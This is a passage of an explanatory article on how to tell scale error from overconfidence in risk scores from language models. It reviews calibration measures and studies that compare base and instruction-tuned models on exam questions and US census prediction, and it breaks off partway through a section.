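# Scale error and overconfidence in the probabilities given by instruction-tuned language models

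## Two ways a probability can be wrong

A risk score is the probability that a model assigns to a yes-or-no outcome for one case, such as a particular patient developing a disease or a particular person earning more than 50,000 dollars a year. Statisticians have long built formulas to calculate risk scores. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also produce them from just a written description of the case, without being given earlier cases to learn from. Researchers have already used these models to estimate medical risks, predict financial fraud and fill gaps in surveys, as Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues note in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025).

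Such scores can be wrong in two ways. In a scale error, all the scores for a task are too high, or all are too low. In overconfidence, the scores are closer to 0 and 1 than the information behind them justifies. The two errors have different causes and need different corrections, but they can look the same on part of the data.

PLCOm2012 is a statistical formula that estimates a smoker's risk of lung cancer within six years from age, education, smoking history and several other facts. In *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* (2017), ten Haaf, Jeon and colleagues tested it alongside eight other models and described a proposed rule for using it: people with a risk of 1.51% or more qualify for screening. If a faulty formula doubled every risk, a person with a real risk of 0.8% would come out at 1.6% and qualify for a scan. The faulty formula would still rank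 smokers in the right order, so a clinic with room for a hundred scans could still find the hundred people most at risk. But the 1.51% rule depends on the number itself, so it would send far too many people for scans.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies. Among all the cases that receive a score of 0.3, the outcome should occur in 30%, and likewise for every other score. Write $r$ for the score and $Y$ for the outcome, with $Y=1$ if it occurs and $Y=0$ if it does not. Calibration then means

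$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{score}=r)=r \quad \text{for every } r.$$

A calibration curve shows whether this condition holds. It plots how often the outcome occurred (vertical axis) against the score (horizontal axis), and perfect calibration is the diagonal. The scores were too high where the curve runs below the diagonal, because the outcome occurred less often than they implied, and too low where it runs above.

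Calibration always refers to some population, and populations differ in their base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs:

$$\bar y=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

In one arm of a trial that ten Haaf and colleagues used, 754 of 40,600 current and former smokers developed lung cancer within six years, a base rate of 1.9%. In one arm of another trial, which admitted only heavier smokers, 1,030 of 26,722 people did, a rate of 3.9%. A model that gave everyone a risk of 1.9% would be calibrated for the first group but would give about half the actual risk for the second, and it would be useless for choosing whom to screen. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that a constant score equal to the base rate satisfies the definition of calibration, so calibration cannot measure how well a model tells cases apart.

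The measure for telling cases apart is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher score than a random case without it. With $r^{+}$ for the score of the case with the outcome and $r^{-}$ for the score of the other, and counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUC}=P(r^{+}>r^{-})+\tfrac12 P(r^{+}=r^{-}).$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every lung cancer risk doesn't change it.

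Even the best possible model will usually have an AUC below 1, because cases with identical descriptions can have different outcomes. For example, two smokers can give the same answers on a questionnaire, but only one develops cancer. This is called outcome uncertainty. The exam questions that developers usually use to test language models do not have it. Each question has one right answer, and a model with the relevant knowledge can justifiably give that answer a probability of 0.99. For both smokers, the right score is the share of people with the same answers who develop cancer, and more knowledge about cancer in general would not move that score to 0 or 1.

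The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the cases into bins by score (Cruz and colleagues use ten bins of equal width), takes the gap between the mean score and the observed frequency in each bin, drops the sign of the gap, and averages over the bins in proportion to their size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\bar r_m-\bar y_m\,\bigr| .$$

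Here $B_m$ is a bin, $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in it, and $\bar r_m$ and $\bar y_m$ are its mean score and its observed frequency. The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. Good ranking and good calibration both reduce it, so a poor Brier score does not reveal which of them is lacking.

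Two further measures keep the sign. Signed calibration error is the mean score minus the observed frequency, $\bar r-\bar y$, and a positive value means that the scores are too high on average. Confidence bias starts from the answer that the model favours: yes if the score is above 0.5, no if it is below. The model's confidence in that answer is $r$ or $1-r$, whichever is larger, and

$$\text{confidence bias}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(r_i,\,1-r_i)\;-\;\text{share of favoured answers that are right}.$$

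A positive value means the model was more confident in its answers than their accuracy justified. Cruz and colleagues compute the quantity bin by bin, but because they keep the signs, the bins add up to this difference. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same difference, which it takes from psychology and calls overconfidence.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

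A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that users like, which produces an instruction-tuned model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that the general public mostly uses instruction-tuned models. People use these models through a chat template, the fixed formatting that separates the user's words from the model's.

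There are two main ways to obtain a risk score from either kind of model. One is to read it off the next-token probabilities. Cruz and colleagues describe a survey respondent in a short list of facts and then ask a multiple-choice question: was this person's income below 50,000 dollars (answer A) or above (answer B)? The model need not write anything. The researcher looks up the probabilities of the two letters as the next token and takes

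$$r=\frac{P(\text{letter for “above”})}{P(\text{letter for “above”})+P(\text{letter for “below”})}.$$

If the letters have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32, the token probability is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.32) = 0.6. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its place in the list, so Cruz and colleagues ask the question with the answers in both orders and average the results.

The other way is to ask for a number. A user asks for the probability that the person's income is above 50,000 dollars, and the model writes a stated probability, such as 0.35. Anyone with a chatbot can get one, while token probabilities require either a copy of the model or a provider that discloses them. The two can differ even for the same model and person. A token probability describes how likely a letter is to come next in a text, and a stated probability is itself a piece of text, so neither has to match a frequency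 among real people. Whether either does must be tested, and the same measures apply to both.

### Four patterns and one line

In *The Calibration of Expert Judgment*, a chapter first published in 2002, Koehler, Brenner and Griffin (2012) distinguish four typical patterns of error in the probabilities that people give. In overprediction, every judgement is higher than the matching frequency, and in underprediction, every judgement is lower. In over-extremity, judgements are closer to 0 and 1 than the frequencies are, and in under-extremity, they are too close to the middle. In these terms, a scale error is overprediction or underprediction, and overconfidence is over-extremity.

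One equation covers all four. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so that a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below, and they have no upper or lower limit, which makes it sensible to fit a straight line to them:

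$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}=a+b\,\ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The intercept $a$ and slope $b$ are called the calibration intercept and calibration slope. Perfect calibration is $a=0$ and $b=1$. A negative intercept indicates overprediction and a positive one underprediction, while a slope below 1 indicates overconfidence and a slope above 1 underconfidence, as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* explains for medical models. Overprediction gives a negative intercept because the line runs from the score to the outcome, so scores that are too high need a negative correction.

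Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, give the same relation in terms of probabilities, which makes it easier to see the shape of the calibration curve. If $q$ is the frequency that goes with score $r$, then

$$q=\frac{e^{a}\,r^{b}}{e^{a}\,r^{b}+(1-r)^{b}} .$$

The first case has an intercept of zero and a slope below 1. With a zero intercept, the curve passes through 0, 0.5 and 1 whatever the slope. Between these points, a slope below 1 moves the log-odds towards zero and the frequencies towards 0.5, so the curve lies above the diagonal to the left of 0.5 and below it to the right. The curve is called an inverted sigmoid because it is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle, the reverse of the usual S-shape.

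If the slope is 1 and the intercept $a$ is not zero, the odds of the outcome equal the odds implied by the score times $e^{a}$, the same factor at every point. When this factor is less than 1, the outcome is less likely than the score implies at every score between 0 and 1, so the whole curve lies below the diagonal. When it is more than 1, the whole curve lies above. Cruz and colleagues found inverted sigmoids for instruction-tuned models on census data, while Ren and colleagues, with 31 datasets, often found language models' curves wholly on one side of the diagonal.

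Nearly pure examples also exist outside language models. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. In the first round, their average slopes were between 0.27 and 0.30, with intercepts close to zero. At these values, a judgement of 0.9 corresponds to an actual frequency of about two in three. Medical formulas can err in the same direction. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission in patients* found average slopes between 0.37 and 0.85 for four models that predict death or intensive care admission among COVID-19 patients in low- and middle-income countries.

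*Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* reports a scale error in a formula that predicts whether a patient's circulation returns after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The slope was 0.90, not significantly different from 1, and the intercept was +0.71. Since $e^{0.71}$ is about 2, the odds of circulation returning in this Taiwanese city were roughly twice what the formula gave. A predicted chance of 20% would correspond to an actual chance of about 34%.

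Real scores often combine both errors, and the curve then crosses the diagonal at the score whose log-odds are $a/(1-b)$ instead of at 0.5. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of $-\ln 3$, for example, the crossing is at 0.1. If all the scores for the task are above 0.1, the curve stays below the diagonal and looks like simple overprediction, although the slope of 0.5 means the scores are also overconfident. A one-sided curve is therefore good evidence of a scale error, but it does not rule out overconfidence.

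### Two judges

Two imaginary judges, each with only one of the two errors, show the difference. Judge A has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, so it is overconfident. Judge B has a slope of 1 and an intercept of $-\ln 3$, so it overpredicts. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Judge A's slope takes the square root of those odds, and judge B's intercept divides them by 3. Both give odds of 3 to 1, so the outcome occurs 75% of the time.

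| Score given | How often the outcome occurs for judge A | How often the outcome occurs for judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 3.6% |

A score of 0.9 is too high by the same amount from either judge, so cases with that score don't show how the judges differ. Judge A's score of 0.5 is exactly right and its score of 0.1 is too low, whereas judge B's scores are too high at every level.

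*A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments* (Brenner, Griffin and Koehler, 2012) offers an explanation for all four patterns. It proposes that people respond mainly to how impressive the individual case looks, and adjust too little for the base rate and for how strongly the evidence separates cases with the outcome from cases without it. On this account, overprediction appears when the base rate is low, underprediction when it is high, over-extremity when the evidence is weak, and under-extremity when it is strong.

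Suppose the evidence is a medical test, and both judges say 0.9 after a positive result, 0.1 after a negative one and 0.5 without a test. These probabilities would be right if half of all people had the disease and the test were correct for 90% of both the sick and the healthy. Where Judge A works, half the people are sick, but the test is correct for only 75% of each group. Of 1,000 people, 375 of the 500 sick test positive, as do 125 of the 500 healthy, so 75% of the positives are sick. Judge A has put too much weight on weak evidence. Where Judge B works, the test is 90% accurate, but only a quarter of the people are sick. Of 1,000 people, 225 of the 250 sick test positive, as do 75 of the 750 healthy, so again 75% of the positives are sick. Of the 700 who test negative, 25 are sick, which is the 3.6% in the table. Judge B has read the evidence correctly but started from the wrong base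 rate.

Knowing the base rate may not be enough to prevent this. Brenner and colleagues had business students predict share prices in a simulated market where prices rose for either 30% or 70% of companies. The students later estimated how many of the 100 companies they had seen had risen, and their average answers were nearly correct, at 29.6 and 72.9. Yet in an earlier study by the same group, people who also learned from experience only partly took the base rate into account when judging single cases, and they ignored the strength of the evidence.

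### When the measures confuse the two errors

The ECE cannot distinguish the judges, because it drops the sign of every gap. An ECE of 0.15 is compatible with scores that are 15 points too high throughout, 15 points too low throughout, or too high at the top and too low at the bottom. Confidence bias and signed calibration error do better if the scores cover enough of the range. Here are all three measures for the judges' tested patients, first together and then split by score.

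| Patients | Judge | ECE | Signed calibration error | Confidence bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tested patients | A | 0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| All tested patients | B | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0 |
| Score 0.9 only | A | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Score 0.9 only | B | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Score 0.1 only | A | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Score 0.1 only | B | 0.06 | +0.06 | −0.06 |

Over all patients, judge A has confidence bias but no signed error, while judge B has signed error but no confidence bias. Judge B also ranks patients better, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.75, so a judge can have excellent information and still make a scale error. Among the patients with a score of 0.9, all these differences between the judges disappear.

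That is no accident of the example. When a score is above 0.5 the favoured answer is yes, the confidence in it is $r$, and it is right when $y=1$. The case adds $r-y$ to the confidence bias, which is just what it adds to the signed calibration error. When a score is below 0.5, the favoured answer is no, and the case adds $(1-r)-(1-y)=-(r-y)$. So

$$\text{confidence bias}=\frac1n\Bigl[\sum_{r_i>0.5}(r_i-y_i)\;-\sum_{r_i<0.5}(r_i-y_i)\Bigr].$$

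If every score for a task is above 0.5, the second sum is empty and the two measures are equal, so a model whose scores are simply too high will look overconfident. If every score is below 0.5, the same overprediction gives confidence bias the opposite sign and looks like underconfidence. A researcher who used only confidence bias could therefore test one model on a common outcome and a rare one, and report overconfidence for the common outcome and underconfidence for the rare one, even though the model made the same scale error on both.

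*V-ECE* (2026) proposes a finer version that splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, again according to the favoured answer. The parts are 0.15 and 0 for judge A, and 0.045 and 0.045 for judge B. The split therefore reveals judge B's scale error, which cancels out in the confidence bias. It cannot help when all the scores fall on one side of 0.5, because only one kind of gap can then appear.

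The confusion predates language models and is partly about terminology. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, note that earlier reviewers had used "overconfidence" both for over-extremity and for a curve that lies entirely below the diagonal. They reject the second usage and call that pattern "a bias to call items true". They also describe two ways psychologists collect probabilities. In a full-scale task, people rate the probability that a statement is true from 0 to 1. In a half-scale task, which they suggest is more common, people choose one of two answers and rate their confidence in it from 0.5 to 1. An overconfident person's curve in a half-scale task lies entirely below the diagonal, as does an overpredicting person's in a full-scale task. A curve below the diagonal therefore means different things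 depending on whether the horizontal axis shows the probability of a fixed outcome or confidence in a chosen answer.

Many medical studies fit the slope first and then estimate the intercept separately with the slope held at 1, so that the intercept measures whether the scores are too high or too low on average. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) follows this practice. For judge A's patients with a score of 0.9, an intercept estimated this way would be $\ln 3-\ln 9=-\ln 3$, the same as judge B's, and no slope could be fitted because a line needs at least two different scores. The intercept and slope separate the two errors cleanly when the scores are widely spread, but data with a narrow spread may not be enough to tell them apart.

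## Tests on questions with known answers

The belief that instruction tuning makes language models overconfident comes mostly from tests on exam questions. Because these questions have an answer key, a researcher can easily check how often a model is right when it gives an answer a probability of, say, 0.9. The most widely used collection, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

Calibration plots in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 show that the model's calibration was much worse after post-training (all the training that follows the base model) than before it. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, point out that this post-training combined instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred responses, and that OpenAI did not separate the two effects. They compared Google's base model PaLM with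 its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, using the probability of the whole written answer as the confidence. They concluded that tuning had worsened calibration, but the ECE rose only on ambiguous questions, from 0.316 to 0.356, and fell from 0.141 to 0.098 on unambiguous ones.

### Six base models and their tuned versions

Later work gives a clearer picture. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only through the chat template, so nobody could tell whether the training or the template did the damage. This study therefore also ran the tuned models with the same plain prompt as the base models. The scores are the token probabilities of all four answer letters, so each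 question supplies one score for a right answer and three for wrong ones. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Tuning tripled the ECE, and the chat template raised it further, accounting for about a sixth of the total increase. The Brier score got worse even though the models answered more questions correctly, which suggests that worse probabilities, rather than lost knowledge, were the cause. The increase in ECE varied a lot between models. With the template, the larger Llama model's ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109, while the smaller Gemma model's rose from 0.062 to 0.421.

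Calibration can also get worse when accuracy hardly changes. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked models whether sentences from medical abstracts described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. They tested Pythia, a family of base models, and Dolly, which is Pythia after instruction tuning, among others. With 12 billion parameters, Pythia was right 23% of the time and Dolly 21%, both slightly worse than guessing. Pythia's confidence was appropriately low, with an ECE of 0.15, but Dolly's ECE was 0.56. Both are small, old models, and neither could do the task.

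It is less clear which part of the tuning is responsible. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 tests with open-ended trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered without reasoning first were nearly always well calibrated, while tuned models were often overconfident. For one model, Mistral 7B, they could measure calibration at successive stages of training. Calibration was still fairly good after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. It became much worse after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to train the model to favour the one people prefer.

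By contrast, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that supervised fine-tuning alone seriously harms calibration. They fine-tuned several base models on one set of example responses and tested them on MMLU. The two studies used different training data, questions and measures of confidence, any of which could explain the disagreement.

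### Rating an answer

Token probabilities come from a model as it answers a question. Researchers can also show a model an answer and ask how likely that answer is to be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* does this in three ways. The model states a percentage, picks a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", or says whether the answer is true, with the probability of the word "true" used as the score. The model rates each of the four options separately.

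Tuned models again did worse than base models, but here the base models were often poor too. For stated percentages, the average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models with the chat template. The smaller tuned Gemma model's ratings were close to useless. Its ECE was 0.71, and a model that gave 100% to every option would have an ECE of 0.75, because only one option in four is right.

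In the same study, the researchers also varied who appeared to have given the answer, by placing each option in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. The tuned models were more confident in an answer that appeared to be their own, whether it was right or wrong. The difference averaged 16 percentage points with the true-or-false question, 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, would produce the opposite effect. A simple remedy may be to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating.

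OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. It is the only commercial model in the study and no longer OpenAI's newest. There was no base version to compare it with, so the result can't show how tuning affected it.

Since exactly one option is right, the four ratings for a question should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, for answers in the model's own turn, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn. The mean score was therefore about 0.50 to 0.79 in the model's turn and 0.34 to 0.61 in the user's turn, although only a quarter of the options were right. Scores that are too high on average are overprediction, though the study calls this overconfidence. The pattern looks very much like the "bias to call items true" that Ariely and colleagues wanted to keep separate from overconfidence in people.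 The averages don't show whether the scores were too high at every level, so the models may well have been overconfident too.

Better calibration would not necessarily make such ratings consistent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and that common methods of reducing calibration error left these inconsistencies unchanged.

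### Polarised probabilities

An average calibration error gives little information about how the scores are distributed. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, examined the scores in a benchmark of up to 20 models from several developers. In one experiment, they recorded the token probabilities of the answer letters for questions ranging from factual recall to graduate-level science. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on a single letter, whatever the question, a pattern Müller and colleagues call polarisation. Mistral's models were an exception. Cruz and colleagues had already found the same pattern in questions with two answers.

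A model's scores can be polarised without being overconfident. A model that always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated on easy questions that it gets right 99% of the time, but overconfident by 39 points on hard questions that it gets right 60% of the time. The score doesn't help to find the wrong answers in either case. Scores can therefore have an ECE close to zero and still carry no information about individual questions, which is why Müller and colleagues publish calibration plots along with the ECE.

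Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral tended to settle on one option early in the reasoning, and their probabilities were as polarised as those of ordinary tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options at length, their probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but those methods are not public, and the comparison covers only six reasoning models. A reasoning model has also usually written its conclusion before it gives its letter, so a high probability may only mean that the letter matches the text before it.

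Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole responses, and found that reasoning can even make models underconfident. When base models worked through school math problems step by step, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. If 70% of the samples agree and the answer is right nearly every time, the confidence is almost 30 points too low. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-level ones.

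The second experiment by Müller and colleagues covered 685,000 long responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. It excluded base models because they could not handle the task well enough. The stated probabilities clustered at a few high values, and for the instruction-tuned models they were unrelated to accuracy. The reasoning models did slightly better, especially gpt-oss. Of the four confidence measures tested, only agreement among ten repeated responses was well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues had less encouraging results for tuned models with a similar measure, so agreement is probably the best of the four but not a safe choice. Measuring agreement also takes ten times as much computing as generating a single response.

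### Wrong numbers in the right order

Müller and colleagues argue that a polarised model has lost the information that would separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and that no later correction can recover it. This is true if the scores are all the same, but if right answers tend to get higher scores, the order of the scores is still useful. Scores of 0.97 and 0.999, for example, look almost identical on a calibration plot, but their odds are about 32 to 1 and 999 to 1.

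Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested for this in 15 chat models, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Their score is the token probability of the letter that the model chose. Most of the models gave probabilities above 0.95 even where they were right only 60% of the time. Plaut and colleagues then calculated an AUC in which the outcome is that the model's answer is right. These four models show the range:

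| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78% | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Falcon 7B had the lowest calibration error of all 15 models, but it was the least accurate and the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across the models, accuracy correlated strongly with AUC, which measures that separation (0.81), and hardly at all with calibration error (−0.07). The two Llama models differed little in accuracy or AUC, yet one had less than half the calibration error of the other. Calibration seems to depend on details of how a model was made that have little to do with how much it knows.

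The ranking is good enough to be useful in practice. Plaut and colleagues let the models decline to answer when the score was below a threshold, which they chose using just 20 questions with known answers. This method needs a well-placed threshold but doesn't need the probabilities to be right. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and declining earned nothing. On a scale where 100 is a perfect result, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 2.5 to 27.9 and the larger Llama 3.0 model from 35.2 to 46.5. GPT-4o gained only 1.5, having made fewer mistakes to begin with.

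The study covers only chat models, because many of the base models did not answer in the required format, so it can't show what tuning changed. It also leaves out OpenAI's reasoning models of the time, such as o1, whose token probabilities the company did not disclose. There is even less evidence on today's leading commercial models. Their developers rarely release the base versions, so outsiders usually can't compare models before and after tuning, the method that produced the clearest results on smaller models.

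### What an answer key cannot reveal

In a multiple-choice test, each letter stands for a different answer from one question to the next. In one question about the nitrogen cycle that Plaut and colleagues used, A is lightning and B is cellular respiration. A model that gives every patient too high a risk of diabetes makes the same mistake about the same event each time, but a multiple-choice test has no event that recurs across questions. The closest equivalent to this mistake is a preference for a particular letter, which researchers treat as a nuisance and try to remove.

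A test that scores all four options of a multiple-choice question also can't detect overprediction. If the four letters share all the probability, the scores for each question add up to 1 and their mean is exactly 0.25. One option in four is right, so the signed calibration error is zero however bad the model is. If some of the probability goes to other tokens, the mean drops below 0.25, and the scores can only look too low on average. Scoring only the chosen answer doesn't help, because signed calibration error and confidence bias are then the same number, and scores that are too high can't be distinguished from scores that are too extreme.

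This restriction doesn't apply when the model rates each option separately. "This answer is right" is then the same event in every question, with a base rate of 25%, and the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. When researchers used this design, the ratings were far too high on average. So the absence of scale errors from most of this literature is weak evidence that models don't make them.

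Accuracy causes a different difficulty. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most

$$1-\text{accuracy}.$$

The limit is 0.40 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted this limit against their results and found that, apart from the limit, accuracy had little relation to calibration error among the overconfident models. A model can therefore appear to become better calibrated just by learning more answers. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its answers to medical licensing questions a probability of about 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. But if both models gave about 0.96 to nearly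 every answer, the same gap would appear just because GPT-4 knew more medicine.

This can't explain why tuning makes calibration worse, since the tuned versions of the six models were more accurate than the base versions but had higher calibration errors. But it makes exam results a poor guide to calibration in cases with outcome uncertainty. A model that always gives its top answer a probability of 0.99 can become well calibrated on exam questions by learning more, but not on questions about people whose descriptions leave the outcome open.

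## Predictions about people in the US census

Cruz and colleagues tested how well calibrated language models are when a description of a person does not determine the outcome. They used the 2018 American Community Survey, in which about 3.2 million people answered the US Census Bureau's questions about income, work, health, travel and housing. They described one respondent at a time to the models and asked, for example, whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They then compared the models' scores with the respondents' answers.

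Census predictions test calibration better than exam questions do, because no amount of general knowledge justifies near-certainty about most people's incomes. Cruz and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard program that combines many decision trees, on data from 1.5 million other respondents, and the answer it rated most likely was still wrong for 18% of people. A language model whose confidence in its answers averages 90% is therefore almost certainly overconfident. Researchers can also vary the uncertainty by adding facts to the description or leaving them out.

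### From a survey row to a score

Cruz and colleagues wrote a software package, folktexts, that turns each row of the survey into a prompt. The prompt begins by describing the respondent as a participant in a 2018 survey of US residents. A language model that has seen no earlier cases needs this description to identify the population, whereas a statistical formula takes its population from the data used to fit it. Short sentences then list facts about the respondent. The income prompt lists ten: age, education, occupation, weekly working hours, type of employer, marital status, sex, race, place of birth and position in the household. The prompt ends with a question based on the census questionnaire, followed by two lettered answers.

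For token probabilities, the software averages the scores from both orders of the answers. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.9 whichever answer it stands for. The score for a high income is then 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, and the average is 0.5. A preference for one letter therefore pulls scores towards 0.5, but it can't bias them towards high incomes.

Numeric prompting instead has the model state a probability. The prompt includes the start of the answer, "0.". The model supplies the remaining digits in two steps, and the software takes the most likely number at each step. This is closer to how people use chatbots, although the model cannot reason before it answers.

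The study covers eight base models with 2 to 141 billion parameters, their instruction-tuned versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which have no public base versions. The paper mentions 17 models, but its final tables list 18. The income test used 160,000 respondents. Four other tasks asked whether people had a job, commuted for more than 20 minutes, had moved in the past year, or had public health insurance.

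### Income scores before and after tuning

These are the income results for some of the models:

| Model | AUC, token probability | ECE, token probability | AUC, stated probability | ECE, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
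| Yi 34B, base | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Yi 34B, tuned | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

Most of the models ranked people well. With token probabilities, the larger ones beat the AUC of 0.79 reached by logistic regression, a simple statistical method that Cruz and colleagues trained on 1.5 million respondents. XGBoost reached 0.90. But no language model's token probabilities had an ECE below 0.14, compared with 0.03 for logistic regression and 0.00 for XGBoost.

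Tuning raised the ECE of the token probabilities in six of the eight pairs on income, and in 29 of the 40 comparisons across all five tasks. The change in confidence was more consistent. The base version of Llama 3 70B was right 70% of the time and underconfident by 0.07, so its average confidence was about 63%. After tuning, it was right 69% of the time and its AUC was still 0.86, but it was overconfident by 0.22, so its average confidence was about 91%. That would have been too high even for XGBoost, the most accurate model in the study, which was right 82% of the time.

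The score distributions show the same change. Base models gave nearly everyone a similar, middling score, while tuned models often gave scores close to 0 or 1. For the largest models, the tuned versions' calibration curves were too flat in the middle, an inverted sigmoid shape that indicates overconfidence, while the base versions were underconfident.

Tuning seems to have changed the models' probabilities much more than how the models arrived at them. Cruz and colleagues shuffled one fact at a time, such as occupation, among the respondents and measured how far the AUC fell. Base and tuned versions of the same model relied on much the same facts.

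### Asking for a number instead

Numeric prompting reduced the ECE of tuned models in 39 of 46 comparisons across the five tasks. On the income task, GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Confidence bias also fell to around zero for most tuned models, so the overconfidence in their token probabilities largely disappeared when they stated a number. Base models had mixed results and were now more overconfident than the tuned models. The ECE of the base Mistral 7B rose from 0.20 to 0.36.

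Stated probabilities usually gave a slightly lower AUC, such as 0.83 instead of 0.85 for GPT-4o mini on income. Cruz and colleagues suggest that ties are the reason. Stated probabilities take only a few values, so many people get the same score, and the AUC counts a tie as only half a success. Employment was an exception, with the tuned Mixtral 8x22B's AUC rising from 0.60 to 0.87.

Cruz and colleagues found at least one well-calibrated model for every task, but it was not always the same model. Some of these models were still of little use. The tuned Gemma 2B had the lowest ECE for predicting who had moved house, at 0.02, but its AUC was 0.50, so its scores were no better than chance at separating people who had moved from those who had not. The tuned Llama 3 70B did much better on employment, with an ECE of 0.05 and an AUC of 0.88. Without outcome data, a user could not have known which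 model to trust on which task.

### Descriptions with fewer facts

To vary the uncertainty, Cruz and colleagues started with only two facts about each person and added two more at a time. They used Mixtral 8x7B and its token probabilities. Their plots give the ECE at each step, the spread of the scores (a standard deviation) and what appears to be their mean:

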